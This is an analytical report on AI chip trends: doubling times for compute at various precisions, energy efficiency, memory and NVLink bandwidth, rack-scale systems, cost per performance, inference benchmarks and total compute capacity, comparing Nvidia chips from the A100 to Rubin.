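Energy efficiency has improved a little more slowly. Operations per watt at 32-bit precision doubled every three years up to 2023. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years for leading chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI repeated the 40% figure but put the doubling time at about 2.7 years. Those two figures are inconsistent, because 40% annual growth doubles efficiency in 2.1 years, while doubling in 2.7 years takes only 29% annual growth.

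### From the A100 to Rubin at fixed precision

Specifications often list "sparse" speeds, which assume that the chip can skip some of the numbers in a calculation. Dense speeds count every operation and are safer to compare. The table gives dense speeds in TFLOP/s, or trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Rated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | – | – | 400 W |
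| H100 | 990 | 1,980 | – | 700 W |
| B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 1,000 W |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 1,800 or 2,300 W |

The A100's speed is calculated from the H100's, using the ratio of about 0.315 in Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*. The B200's 8-bit and 4-bit speeds are one eighth of the totals for an eight-chip server in Nvidia's *DGX B200 Technical Specifications* (2026), and its 16-bit speed comes from a listing by the cloud company Verda. Rubin's speeds come from Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet, which still lists them as preliminary.

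Nvidia announced these chips 22, 24 and 22 months apart. From the H100 to the B200, for example, 16-bit speed grew by a factor of 2.27, which is 1.18 doublings in 24 months, or one every 20.3 months. The last column uses lower precision for newer chips, with 16 bits for the A100, 8 for the H100 and 4 for the B200 and Rubin.

| Step | 16 bits throughout | 8 bits throughout | Precision falls from 16 to 4 bits |
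|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 | 13.2 months | – | 8.3 months |
| H100 to B200 | 20.3 months | 20.3 months | 11.0 months |
| B200 to Rubin | 26.5 months | 11.2 months | 11.2 months |
| Whole period | 18.5 months | 14.6 months | 10.0 months |

Counting from first shipments instead gives 16-bit doubling times of about 17, 22 and 24 months, which still lengthen, but by less. The GB200, the version of the B200 that Nvidia sells in racks, is about 11% faster, at 2,500 TFLOP/s according to SemiAnalysis. Using it in place of the B200 changes the last two 16-bit doubling times to 18 and 32 months.

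The slower growth at 16 bits is at least partly a design choice. The H100 and B200 are twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, but Rubin is 4.4 times as fast, which suggests that Nvidia gave more of the chip to low-precision arithmetic. Nvidia had already made a similar choice with the GB300, an upgrade to the GB200. By Nvidia's figures, the GB300 rack is 50% faster than the GB200 rack at 4 bits and no faster at 8 or 16.

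At fixed precision, Rubin therefore brings the quickest improvement in the table for developers who can train in 8 bits and the slowest for those who need 16. Which series matters more depends on the precision developers use for their largest jobs, and that precision has been falling. Three steps by one company are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

A chip's rated speed depends on the type of number it processes as well as the number's length. Rubin's 17,500 TFLOP/s is for 8-bit numbers with a fractional part. For 8-bit whole numbers, an older format for running models, the datasheet lists 250 trillion operations a second, against 4,500 trillion for the B200. A series based on 8-bit whole-number speeds would therefore show a 94% fall from the B200 to Rubin.

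### What lower precision adds

From the A100 to Rubin, speed grew about 13-fold (3.7 doublings) at 16 bits, but 112-fold (6.8 doublings) when precision falls from 16 bits to 4. Lower precision therefore supplied nearly half of the doublings. Two of the extra doublings come from halving the number of bits twice, and the rest comes from Rubin's unusually large advantage at low precision.

Comparing the 10-month doubling time in the last column with Rahman's 2.3 years would overstate any acceleration. The shorter doubling time implies growth almost three times as fast, but more than 70% of the difference, measured in doublings per year, comes from changing the precision. Part of the rest probably comes from comparing Nvidia's best chips with AI chips in general.

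AMD's chips show the same effect. SemiAnalysis lists the MI300X at 2,615 TFLOP/s at 8-bit precision and the MI355X, which AMD announced 18 months later, at 10,066 TFLOP/s at 4-bit precision. Comparing these figures directly gives a doubling time of 9 months. If the MI355X runs half as fast at 8 bits as at 4 bits, as most chips do, the doubling time at fixed precision is 19 months.

Earlier gains were larger still. Epoch AI found that AI chips were on average about 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers as with ordinary 32-bit ones. Only part of that gain came from using fewer bits, because the chips also had tensor cores, which are special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers.

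This source of growth is running out. Common formats have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and a 2-bit number only four. Even going to one bit would allow just two more halvings. Each halving usually brings one doubling, so two would sustain the 10-month pace for 20 months, and only if models still worked well with such coarse numbers.

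Nvidia has now turned to sparsity. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes a company talk that traced a path from 8-bit numbers in 2023, through 4-bit numbers, to "adaptive sparsity" in Rubin. In every group of four numbers, Rubin skips the two closest to zero. Nvidia reported accuracy close to that of the dense version, but it ran the tests itself. Skipping half of the numbers can at most double the speed of a calculation, so this gain is also limited.

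Mixing sparse and dense figures produces another false acceleration. Nvidia advertises Rubin at 50,000 TFLOP/s with sparse 4-bit numbers. Comparing that with the B200's dense figure of 9,000 TFLOP/s implies a doubling every 8.9 months. The doubling time is 11.2 months using dense figures for both chips and 14.9 months using sparse figures for both.

### Speed per square millimetre

Most of the B200's improvement over the H100 comes from its second die. Each B200 die does about 1,125 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, only 14% more than the H100's single die of similar size. If that pace had continued, speed per square millimetre would have taken almost 11 years to double. Rubin is 1.8 times as fast as the B200 at 16 bits and 3.9 times as fast at 8 bits. It also has two large dies, so these gains come from making each die faster.

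Over the 46 months from the H100 to Rubin, speed at 16 bits doubled once per die and twice per chip. At 8 bits, speed per die doubled about every 21 months. The doubling time per square millimetre therefore lengthened sharply with the B200 and shortened again with Rubin, but at 16 bits it is still about twice as long as it was between the A100 and the H100.

Chipmakers can keep adding dies to each package for a while. Rubin Ultra has four, according to heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026). Adding dies raises speed per chip without any improvement in the silicon, but the larger packages need more power and cooling.

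### Speed per watt

Rubin's efficiency is uncertain because its power rating is unsettled. One comparison in Nvidia's datasheet assumes 1,800 watts per chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* reports an increase to 2,300 watts, citing an unofficial source. For the B200, the table below uses the 1,000 watts per chip that Sun lists for eight-chip servers.

| Step | 16 bits throughout | 8 bits throughout | Precision falls from 16 to 4 bits |
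|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 | 26 months | – | 12 months |
| H100 to B200 | 36 months | 36 months | 14 months |
| B200 to Rubin at 1,800 W | no gain | 20 months | 20 months |
| B200 to Rubin at 2,300 W | 23% worse | 29 months | 29 months |

At 16 bits, efficiency has stopped improving, and under the higher power rating it has fallen. At 8 bits, Rubin improved on the B200 faster than the B200 improved on the H100 under either power rating. If the comparison lets precision fall from one chip to the next, the doubling time gets longer at every step, because the B200 gained from a new 4-bit format and Rubin did not.

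The power rating of a full rack suggests that 2,300 watts per chip is more accurate than 1,800. Nvidia rates a Vera Rubin rack at 227 kilowatts at its highest power setting. At 1,800 watts for each of the 72 chips, about 97 kilowatts would be left for processors, switches and everything else, roughly double the equivalent amount in the previous rack. At 2,300 watts, about 61 kilowatts would be left. Nvidia cautions that the rating is for planning power and cooling, and does not predict what a rack will draw on a given job.

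### From eight-chip servers to 72-chip racks

One PFLOP/s is 1,000 TFLOP/s. Nvidia's published 8-bit and 16-bit speeds for the GB200 rack assume sparsity, so the next table shows half those figures.

| System | Chips | Power | 16-bit PFLOP/s | 8-bit PFLOP/s | 8-bit TFLOP/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 5.6 kW for the chips alone | 7.9 | 15.8 | – |
| B200 server | 8 | 14.3 kW | 18 | 36 | 2.5 |
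| GB200 rack | 72 | 132 kW | 180 | 360 | 2.7 |
| Rubin server | 8 | about 24 kW | 32 | 140 | 5.8 |
| Vera Rubin rack | 72 | 227 kW | 288 | 1,260 | 5.6 |
| Rubin Ultra rack (2025 plan) | 144 | 600 kW | – | 5,000 | 8.3 |

The power figure for the GB200 rack is an analyst's estimate, reported in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GB200 NVL72 AI server*. The figure for the Rubin server comes from the manufacturer 2CRSi. DatacenterDynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW* gives the planned power for Rubin Ultra.

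A GB200 rack is almost 23 times as fast at 16 bits as an H100 server from 24 months earlier, a doubling every 5.3 months, but this compares a whole rack with a single server. If the starting point were a rack of four H100 servers, the doubling time would be 9.6 months, and more than a third of the growth would still come from fitting 72 chips in the rack instead of 32.

Vera Rubin kept the number of chips per rack at 72, so the one-off gain from adding chips did not recur. Speed per rack then took 32 months to double at 16 bits and 12 months at 8 bits. The rack's 8-bit speed is 3.5 times its predecessor's because it uses 1.7 times the power and does twice the work per watt. At 16 bits, it does about 7% less work per watt than its predecessor.

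Rubin Ultra's speed gain would rely even more on added power. Its planned rack has four times the 8-bit speed of a Vera Rubin rack, from four times as many dies and about 2.6 times the power. Speed per die would be almost unchanged, and work per watt would rise by half. Nvidia planned it for the second half of 2027, so speed per rack would double every 5.5 to 8 months, counting from Vera Rubin's first shipments. If the rumoured one-year delay to the larger rack is real, the doubling time would be 12 to 14 months.

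Product names can distort these comparisons. Nvidia at first counted dies, so it called this rack NVL576, for its 144 packages of four dies each, and the Vera Rubin rack NVL144. It now calls the Vera Rubin rack NVL72, though the number of chips has not changed. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, describe the Rubin Ultra NVL576 and the later Feynman NVL1152 as systems that span several racks, so their totals do not belong in a series of speeds per rack.

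For an owner with plenty of space but limited electricity, speed per rack matters little. Before allowing for cooling, a 100-megawatt supply could run about 757 GB200 racks (with a total 8-bit speed of about 273,000 PFLOP/s), 440 Vera Rubin racks (555,000 PFLOP/s) or 166 of the planned Rubin Ultra racks (833,000 PFLOP/s). Moving from Vera Rubin to Rubin Ultra would multiply speed per rack by four but the site's total speed by only 1.5.

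Nvidia gives 700,000 PFLOP/s for a 100-megawatt site with Rubin chips, a quarter more than this calculation. It fits 40,000 chips into the site by giving each less power than the rack's highest setting allows, but it still counts every chip at its peak speed. The chips probably could not all run at that speed at once, so dividing Nvidia's total by 100 megawatts overstates Rubin's efficiency.

Nvidia also says that a Vera Rubin rack can produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 rack. Dense 8-bit and 4-bit operations per watt only doubled, so most of that gain must come from other sources, such as faster memory and links, better software or sparsity. In the matching chart for eight-chip servers, Nvidia ran Rubin with sparse numbers and the B200 with dense ones. Some customers may see the tenfold gain, but it doesn't measure compute density.

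### Speed per dollar

Newer chips cost more, but their speed has risen faster than their price. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. For chips sold since 2023, it estimates a shorter doubling time of 1.7 years, with a 90% interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

The newer estimate accounts for precision by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore gets the same score. The correction is incomplete, because a chip that improves at only one precision can still score higher. On this measure, a GB300 offers about 1.3 times the performance per dollar of a GB200, even though only its 4-bit speed is higher.

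Nearly all of the growth in performance per dollar since 2023 came from the move to the B200's generation of chips. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers made that move. Such uneven growth makes the fitted doubling time of 1.7 years less reliable, and using only the first and last quarters gives 2.1 years. The newer series also differs from the long-run figure partly because it weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it. It counts Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what those companies pay to have them made, which makes them look cheaper than Nvidia's.

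Rubin's price will help show whether the faster pace can last. On the same measure, Rubin has about 2.3 times the performance of a GB300, which first shipped 13 months earlier. At 49% a year, performance per dollar would grow by a factor of 1.54 in 13 months, so Rubin could cost about 1.5 times as much as a GB300 and still keep up with the trend.

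## Measuring bandwidth between chips and to memory

An AI chip reaches its rated speed only if data arrives fast enough, which often doesn't happen when a language model is writing text. Bandwidth is therefore often a better guide than FLOP/s to how much text a chip can produce. Bandwidth growth has sped up. The memory bandwidth of Nvidia's leading chips doubled about every 20 months between the A100 and the B200, and about every 15 months between the B200 and Rubin. The bandwidth of the fast links between chips has doubled about every two years since the H100, compared with about every three years before it. Nvidia also raised the number of chips joined at full speed from 8 to 72 in 2024, but kept it at 72 for Rubin.

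### Why chips wait for data

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the parameters they need from memory. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* considers GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, on a server with eight B200 chips that is working for a single user. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters but uses only about 40 billion of them for each token. At 4 bits each, those take up 20 billion bytes, and the eight chips together can read 64 trillion bytes a second:

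reading time = 20 billion / 64 trillion = 0.31 milliseconds

Each parameter needs one multiplication and one addition, or 80 billion operations in all. At 4 bits, the eight chips can do 72,000 trillion operations a second:

arithmetic time = 80 billion / 72,000 trillion = 0.0011 milliseconds

Reading takes about 280 times as long as the arithmetic, so doubling the chips' FLOP/s would save almost nothing.

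Serving many users at once helps, because the chips can read a parameter once and use it for everyone. But GLM-5 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses different parameters for different tokens. With a few hundred users, the chips have to read nearly all 744 billion parameters, and the arithmetic takes as long as the reading only at about 5,200 tokens at a time. If GLM-5 used the same 40 billion parameters for every token, the two would take equally long at about 280 users.

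Long conversations add to the data that the chips must read from memory. The chips store intermediate results for every earlier token, known as the KV cache, and normally read them again for each new token. If 200 AI agents each have a cache of 4 billion bytes, reading all the caches takes 12.5 milliseconds per round of tokens, more than twice the 5.8 milliseconds needed to read the whole model. When the chips read a prompt, arithmetic is usually the limit because they process many of its tokens together. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that the best ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth varies substantially with the model and the task.

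The idea of a "memory wall" dates from 1995, when William Wulf and Sally McKee warned that processors were improving much faster than memory. In *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), Gholami, Yao and colleagues tested the idea on language models by running GPT-2 and BERT-Base, an older model of nearly the same size, on an Intel processor. The two models needed about the same number of operations, but GPT-2 was much slower because it writes one token at a time, which requires reading far more data per operation. The team ran one request at a time, which is the worst case for memory, and notes that the result may not hold for large batches of requests.

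Two Nvidia upgrades give more recent evidence. The H200 has the same die as the H100 but 43% more memory bandwidth and 76% more memory. According to Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, it produces up to 1.9 times as much text as the H100 with Llama 70B. Bandwidth alone can't explain a gain that large, so the extra memory probably helps too, by leaving room for more users at once. The GB300 has the same memory bandwidth as the GB200 but can do 50% more 4-bit operations a second. On GLM 5.3, with each user getting 135 tokens a second, SemiAnalysis measured 16,586 tokens a second per chip for the GB300 and 14,234 for the GB200, a gain of only 17%.

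### The historical baselines

Gholami and colleagues fitted trends to about 20 years of server hardware:

| Quantity | Growth every two years | Doubling time | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic | 3.0× | 15 months | 60,000× |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6× | 35 months | 100× |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 1.4× | 49 months | 30× |

In its 2023 study of 47 AI chips, Epoch AI found that memory bandwidth doubled about every four years, with an interval of three to five years. It gave no trend for interconnect bandwidth, although it had data for 45 chips. It reported that the bandwidth of PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its add-on cards, rose from 32 to 128 billion bytes a second between 2011 and 2023, doubling every six years.

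### Memory bandwidth per chip

AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked on top of each other beside the processor. JEDEC, the industry's standards body, sets a top speed for each version:

| Standard | Published | Trillion bytes per second (TB/s), per stack | Doubling time since the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | Oct 2013 | 0.13 | – |
| HBM2 | Jan 2016 | 0.26 | 27 months |
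| HBM3 | Jan 2022 | 0.82 | 43 months |
| HBM4 | Apr 2025 | 2.05 | 30 months |

The standards show no steady acceleration. Manufacturers also sell memory that is faster than the standard requires, and chip designers can attach more stacks, so bandwidth per chip has grown faster:

| Chip | Announced | Stacks | TB/s | Doubling time since the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | May 2017 | 4 | 0.90 | – |
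| A100 | May 2020 | 5 | 1.56 | 46 months |
| H100 | Mar 2022 | 5 | 3.35 | 20 months |
| B200 | Mar 2024 | 8 | 8.0 | 19 months |
| Rubin | Jan 2026 | 8 | 22 | 15 months |

Dating the chips by first shipment instead gives doubling times of about 41, 26, 21 and 14 months, so with either set of dates each is shorter than the one before.

The doubling time of memory bandwidth was almost the same for the H100 and the B200, so any recent acceleration depends on Rubin. In March 2025 Nvidia planned to give Rubin 13 TB/s, which would have meant a doubling time of 31 months, but it raised the figure to 22 TB/s within a year. More than half of the B200's gain, measured in doublings, came from using eight memory stacks instead of five. Bandwidth per stack had a doubling time of 20 months for the H100, 41 for the B200 and 15 for Rubin, which is too uneven to show a trend.

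From the V100 to Rubin, memory bandwidth per chip doubled every 23 months on average, clearly faster than either baseline. Part of the difference comes from the choice of chips. The table contains only Nvidia's best, while Epoch AI included many ordinary ones and Gholami and colleagues used data going back to the 1990s.

If arithmetic speed had kept outgrowing memory bandwidth at the rates Gholami and colleagues found, the gap between them would have widened almost sixfold from the A100 to Rubin. The table below shows the actual gap as the number of tokens a chip has to process together before arithmetic becomes the limit, for a model that uses all its parameters for every token. A higher number means a wider gap.

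| Chip | 16 bits throughout | Precision falls from 16 to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 201 | 201 |
| H100 | 296 | 296 |
| B200 | 281 | 281 |
| Rubin | 182 | 398 |

Lower precision speeds up arithmetic but also shrinks the parameters the chip has to read, so the two effects largely cancel out. Since 2020, the ratio of arithmetic speed to the rate at which chips can read parameters has doubled for developers who moved to 4 bits and fallen slightly for those who stayed at 16. Memory bandwidth still limits much of the work, but it has nearly kept up with arithmetic speed.

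### Scale-up links

Nvidia's bandwidth figures for NVLink add the traffic in both directions, so a chip rated at 900 billion bytes a second (900 GB/s) can send 450 GB/s and receive 450 GB/s.

| Chip | NVLink per chip, GB/s | Doubling time since the last | Chips usually joined | Total for the group, TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 300 | – | 8 | 2.4 |
| A100 | 600 | 36 months | 8 | 4.8 |
| H100 | 900 | 38 months | 8 | 7.2 |
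| B200 | 1,800 | 24 months | 72, in the GB200 rack | 130 |
| Rubin | 3,600 | 22 months | 72 | 259 |

Most V100 servers had eight chips, each linked directly to only some of the others. A few V100 and A100 systems joined 16 chips.

NVLink's bandwidth per chip doubled every 29 months over the whole period, compared with 49 months in the baseline. The doubling time seems to have shortened with the B200, but the trend depends on where the series starts. The P100, which Nvidia announced in April 2016, had 160 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, so the step from the P100 to the V100 gives a doubling time of 14 months. For memory bandwidth, the same step gives a doubling time of more than 40 months, so adding the P100 does not affect that trend in the same way.

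NVLink bandwidth and 16-bit arithmetic throughput per chip have both grown fourfold since the H100. But 8-bit throughput has grown almost ninefold, so developers who use 8-bit arithmetic have less link bandwidth per operation than they did in 2022. Those who used to send 16-bit numbers now send fewer bytes per number, which makes up for some of the difference.

The total bandwidth of a group of linked chips rose 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings, from the H100 to the GB200 rack, doubling every 5.8 months. Only one of those doublings came from faster links, and the rest came from linking nine times as many chips. With Rubin, the doubling time went back to 22 months.

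Connecting more chips with NVLink can speed up communication more than making each link faster. Suppose a mixture-of-experts model is spread over 64 chips, and each chip has to send one million bytes to every other. With H100s in NVLink groups of eight, 56 of each chip's 63 messages have to leave the group over a network that carries 50 GB/s each way, which takes about 1.1 milliseconds. In a GB200 rack, all 63 messages go over NVLink at 900 GB/s each way and take 0.07 milliseconds. The exchange is 16 times as fast, although NVLink is only twice as fast as on the H100. If Nvidia had doubled NVLink's speed but kept groups of eight, the exchange would still take 1.1 milliseconds.

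Google's TPUs don't fit into this series. Google can join 9,216 of its latest chips, but each links directly only to its nearest neighbours, so data for more distant chips has to pass through those in between.

### Scale-out networks

Beyond the group, data travels over InfiniBand or Ethernet, and each port's speed is usually given in billions of bits per second (Gb/s) in one direction. Eight bits make a byte, so 400 Gb/s is 50 GB/s. The H100's 900 GB/s of NVLink counts both directions, so it is 450 GB/s each way, nine times the speed of the chip's 400 Gb/s network port. Comparing 900 with 400 directly would make NVLink seem only about twice as fast.

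| Port speed | InfiniBand announced | Doubling time since the last | Ethernet standard approved | Doubling time since the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gb/s | June 2014 | – | June 2010 | – |
| 200 Gb/s | Nov 2016 | 29 months | Dec 2017 | – |
| 400 Gb/s | Nov 2020 | 48 months | Dec 2017 | 45 months |
| 800 Gb/s | Mar 2024 | 40 months | Feb 2024 | 74 months |

The IEEE, which sets Ethernet standards, approved 200 and 400 Gb/s together, so the 45 months is an average over two doublings. Companies often sell Ethernet equipment before the standard is final, so the dates are only a rough guide to when buyers could get each speed. The doubling time doesn't get shorter in either column.

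Network bandwidth per chip has grown much faster than port speed, because Nvidia has given each chip more ports. In Nvidia's own V100 servers, eight chips shared four 100 Gb/s ports. The A100 had its own 200 Gb/s port, the H100 and B200 each had a 400 Gb/s port, and a Rubin chip has two 800 Gb/s ports. Bandwidth per chip went from 50 to 1,600 Gb/s in 104 months, doubling every 21 months. The growth was uneven, with no gain from the H100 to the B200 and then a doubling every 11 months from the B200 to Rubin. From the H100 to Rubin, the doubling time averaged 23 months, so measuring only the latest step would give a misleading impression of acceleration.

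### Bandwidth shipped in total

The total memory bandwidth of AI chips has grown much faster than bandwidth per chip because companies have bought many more chips. Epoch AI estimates that chips shipped since 2022 have a combined bandwidth of 70 million TB/s, and that this total has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year, doubling every 5.9 months. It multiplied the number of chips of each type shipped each quarter by that type's bandwidth. Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales together, so Epoch AI used public statements and press reports to estimate how quickly buyers switched to the H200. Trying different versions of the other chips in the calculation gave growth factors of 4.0 to 4.5 a year.

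Between the H100 and the B200, bandwidth per chip grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year. If the average chip improved at that pace, more than two thirds of the doublings in total bandwidth came from larger numbers of chips. The total's doubling time could therefore change because spending changed, even if the technology kept improving at the same pace. The total also counts chips that buyers have not yet installed and leaves out those from smaller makers. It excludes chips shipped before 2022, which makes its early growth look faster.

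Epoch AI estimates that total computing capacity grew more slowly over roughly the same period, by a factor of 3.3 a year. This is further evidence that memory bandwidth has recently kept up with arithmetic.

### The Inference Performance Index

Running a trained model (inference) depends on arithmetic, memory and links between chips, so no single specification shows how much work a chip can do. *Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's attempt to combine all three in one number. According to *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026), the index models how much of a fixed workload each system can serve, measured in GB300-equivalents. For AI agent workloads, it rates a GB300 at about 25 times an H100, although the GB300 has only 2.5 times the 8-bit FLOP/s.

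The GB300's memory bandwidth is only 2.4 times the H100's, so bandwidth alone doesn't explain a 25-fold gain. Part of the rest probably comes from how much memory is left once the chips have stored the model. GLM-5 takes up 372 billion bytes at 4 bits. Eight H100s have 640 billion in total, which leaves about 33 billion per chip for users' conversations. In a rack of 72 GB300s, one copy of the model leaves about 283 billion per chip, more than eight times as much. Each chip can then serve far more agents at once, and each read of the model's parameters serves more of them. The links between chips also matter. In the index, GB300s in groups of 72 have about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of nearly identical B300s in groups of eight.

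In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, Li (2026) combined the index with chip sales and found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Those are doubling times of 5.5 and 8.7 months. Both growth figures cover a single year, so they can't show whether growth is accelerating. Epoch AI's earlier *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated that inference capacity more than triples each year, but it used a different workload, so comparing its estimate with Li's wouldn't show acceleration either.

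Much of the difference between 4.6 and 2.6 could come from buyers replacing one kind of system with another. On the index, a GB300 does about ten times as much agent work per unit of 8-bit compute as an H100. If these were the only two chips in the world, and GB300s went from 20% to 44% of all compute in a year, average agent work per unit of compute would rise by a factor of 1.8, enough to explain the whole difference. The average could then double only once more, when every chip was a GB300, unless newer systems brought a similar gain.

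Measured results also show a much larger gain than FLOP/s would suggest. Artificial Analysis replays real coding-agent sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve while meeting speed targets. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per chip for the GB300 rack and 1.4 for the H200, a 41-fold difference. That is larger than the index's 25-fold gain, even though the H200 is a better chip than the H100. However, a fixed speed target can exaggerate differences, because an older system that barely reaches it can serve very few agents at that speed. The same test showed a 24-fold gain per megawatt.

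The result also depends on how heavily the tester loads the system. In a November 2026 test that Nexithon Technologies describes, a Vera Rubin system produced 48,929 tokens a second for 1,536 simultaneous requests, but each user got 32. With five requests it produced 804 tokens a second, and each user got 161. Total output differed 61-fold on the same type of hardware, so an analyst calculating a doubling time has to compare systems at the same speed per user.

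Software and storage can also raise output per chip. The storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius ran coding agents for eight hours on one server with eight B300 chips. When they added shared storage for the results of earlier steps, output per chip rose 3.7-fold because the chips no longer had to recompute those results. An analyst tracking throughput over time would count this gain as progress in chips unless they kept the software and storage the same.

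*Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that in Nvidia's own tests with coding agents, Rubin achieved up to 30 times the GB300 rack's throughput per megawatt. Rubin's memory bandwidth is 2.75 times the GB300's and its NVLink is twice as fast, so most of a 30-fold gain must come from elsewhere or from the choice of operating point. The specifications are a safer basis for a doubling time, though they probably understate some customers' gains.

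### Copper, light and energy per bit

Electrical signals fade as they travel along copper wire, and fade faster at higher frequencies. At the speeds of current NVLink connections, a plain copper cable works over only a metre or two, about the height of a rack. Optical fibre carries data much further, but converting signals to light and back costs money and uses energy. Hot Chips' *AI Rack Tutorial* (2025) advises using copper wherever possible and optics only where necessary.

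Nvidia followed this approach in the GB200 rack, which joins its 72 chips with more than 5,000 copper cables. It estimated that optical parts would have added about 20 kilowatts. A link's power is its speed in bits per second multiplied by its energy per bit. A standard optical module draws about 30 watts to carry 1,600 Gb/s, or about 19 trillionths of a joule per bit. A Rubin chip sends 14,400 Gb/s over NVLink, so it would need nine modules, which would draw 270 watts. With a matching module at the other end of each link, the links in a 72-chip rack would use about 39 kilowatts, roughly a sixth of the rack's rated power.

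If the energy per bit stayed the same, every doubling of bandwidth would double this power. Nvidia's newest network switches put the optical parts in the same package as the switch chip, which Nvidia says cuts the power from 30 watts to 9. At that efficiency, the links in a Rubin rack would need about 12 kilowatts. The saving would allow about 1.7 doublings of bandwidth at constant power, or roughly three years of growth at NVLink's recent pace. It matters most for systems that span several racks, because copper cannot reach that far at full speed. Another large increase in the number of linked chips would therefore depend on optics.

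Memory bandwidth has a different limit, the space along the die's edge, because HBM stacks have to sit right next to the processor. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* describes the shortage of this space, which engineers call the shoreline. The B200 has room for eight stacks because it has two dies. Rubin also has eight stacks, and gets its extra bandwidth from HBM4, which has twice as many data wires per stack and runs each one faster. Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra has four dies and room for 16 stacks, so its bandwidth per chip could double even if the memory did not improve.

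## Growth in total computing capacity, training runs and algorithmic efficiency

Developers gain computing power by buying more chips and better ones. The total computing power of the AI chips that companies buy each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, which is slower than in 2023. The training compute of the largest language models has doubled about every five months since 2020, with no clear sign of acceleration. Better algorithms and data let developers achieve more with the same compute, but estimates of the gain vary too widely, from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, to show whether it is speeding up.

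### New capacity and installed capacity

Epoch AI counts computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same amount. New capacity is the computing power chipmakers sell in a quarter. Installed capacity is roughly the sum of all past sales minus the chips owners have retired.

Installed capacity reacts slowly to a change in sales because it includes chips from earlier years. In this imaginary example, sales grow sixfold in the second year and 2.5-fold in every later year:

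| Year | Sales | Growth in sales | Installed total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | – | 12 | – |
| 2 | 60 | 6× | 72 | 6× |
| 3 | 150 | 2.5× | 222 | 3.1× |
| 4 | 375 | 2.5× | 597 | 2.7× |
| 5 | 938 | 2.5× | 1,535 | 2.6× |

Sales growth drops to 2.5× at once, but in year 5 the total is still growing slightly faster than that. If sales then stayed at 938 for another year, the total would still rise by 61%. A slowdown would therefore show up first in sales, although they are noisier than the total.

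Epoch AI's sales estimates from January 2026 show the same lag. The next table adds up its figures for Nvidia and Google, in millions of H100-equivalents. It leaves out other chipmakers because Epoch AI has no data on them before 2024, and including them from then on would overstate growth.

| Quarter | Sales in the quarter | Growth over a year earlier | Total sold since the start of 2022 | Growth over a year earlier |
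|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | 0.09 | – | 0.28 | – |
| Q4 2023 | 0.53 | 5.9× | 1.57 | 5.6× |
| Q4 2024 | 1.52 | 2.9× | 5.62 | 3.6× |
| Q3 2025 | 3.17 | 3.1× | 13.5 | 3.3× |

Sales growth halved in 2024, while growth in total computing capacity fell by about a third. In the year to the third quarter of 2025, sales growth picked up slightly while growth in total capacity kept falling.

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that quarterly sales from all makers had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, which lengthened the doubling time from 4.6 months to 9. The fast growth of 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when buyers rushed to get Nvidia's new H100. Epoch AI also found some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but it was not statistically significant. Any further slowdown may only be a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia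 had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its quarter to July. Nvidia's sales of about $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in the following quarter will help test that explanation.

Epoch AI earlier estimated 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. It described this as growth in "total available computing capacity" but fitted it to quarterly sales, so the estimate, like the later one, measures growth in new capacity. The earlier estimate is higher at least partly because it includes the surge of 2023.

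Growth of 2.5-fold a year is slightly above the longer-term average. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA chip production* found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. That figure includes the 2023 surge, so growth in the other years must have averaged less than that.

Growth in a single quarter can be a misleading guide to the annual trend. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, a rate that would mean 16-fold growth if it continued for a year. Epoch AI's January estimates put Google's TPUs at about 0.8 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2025, so growth over the year was about 2.5-fold, the same as the trend for all chips.

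### The largest data centre

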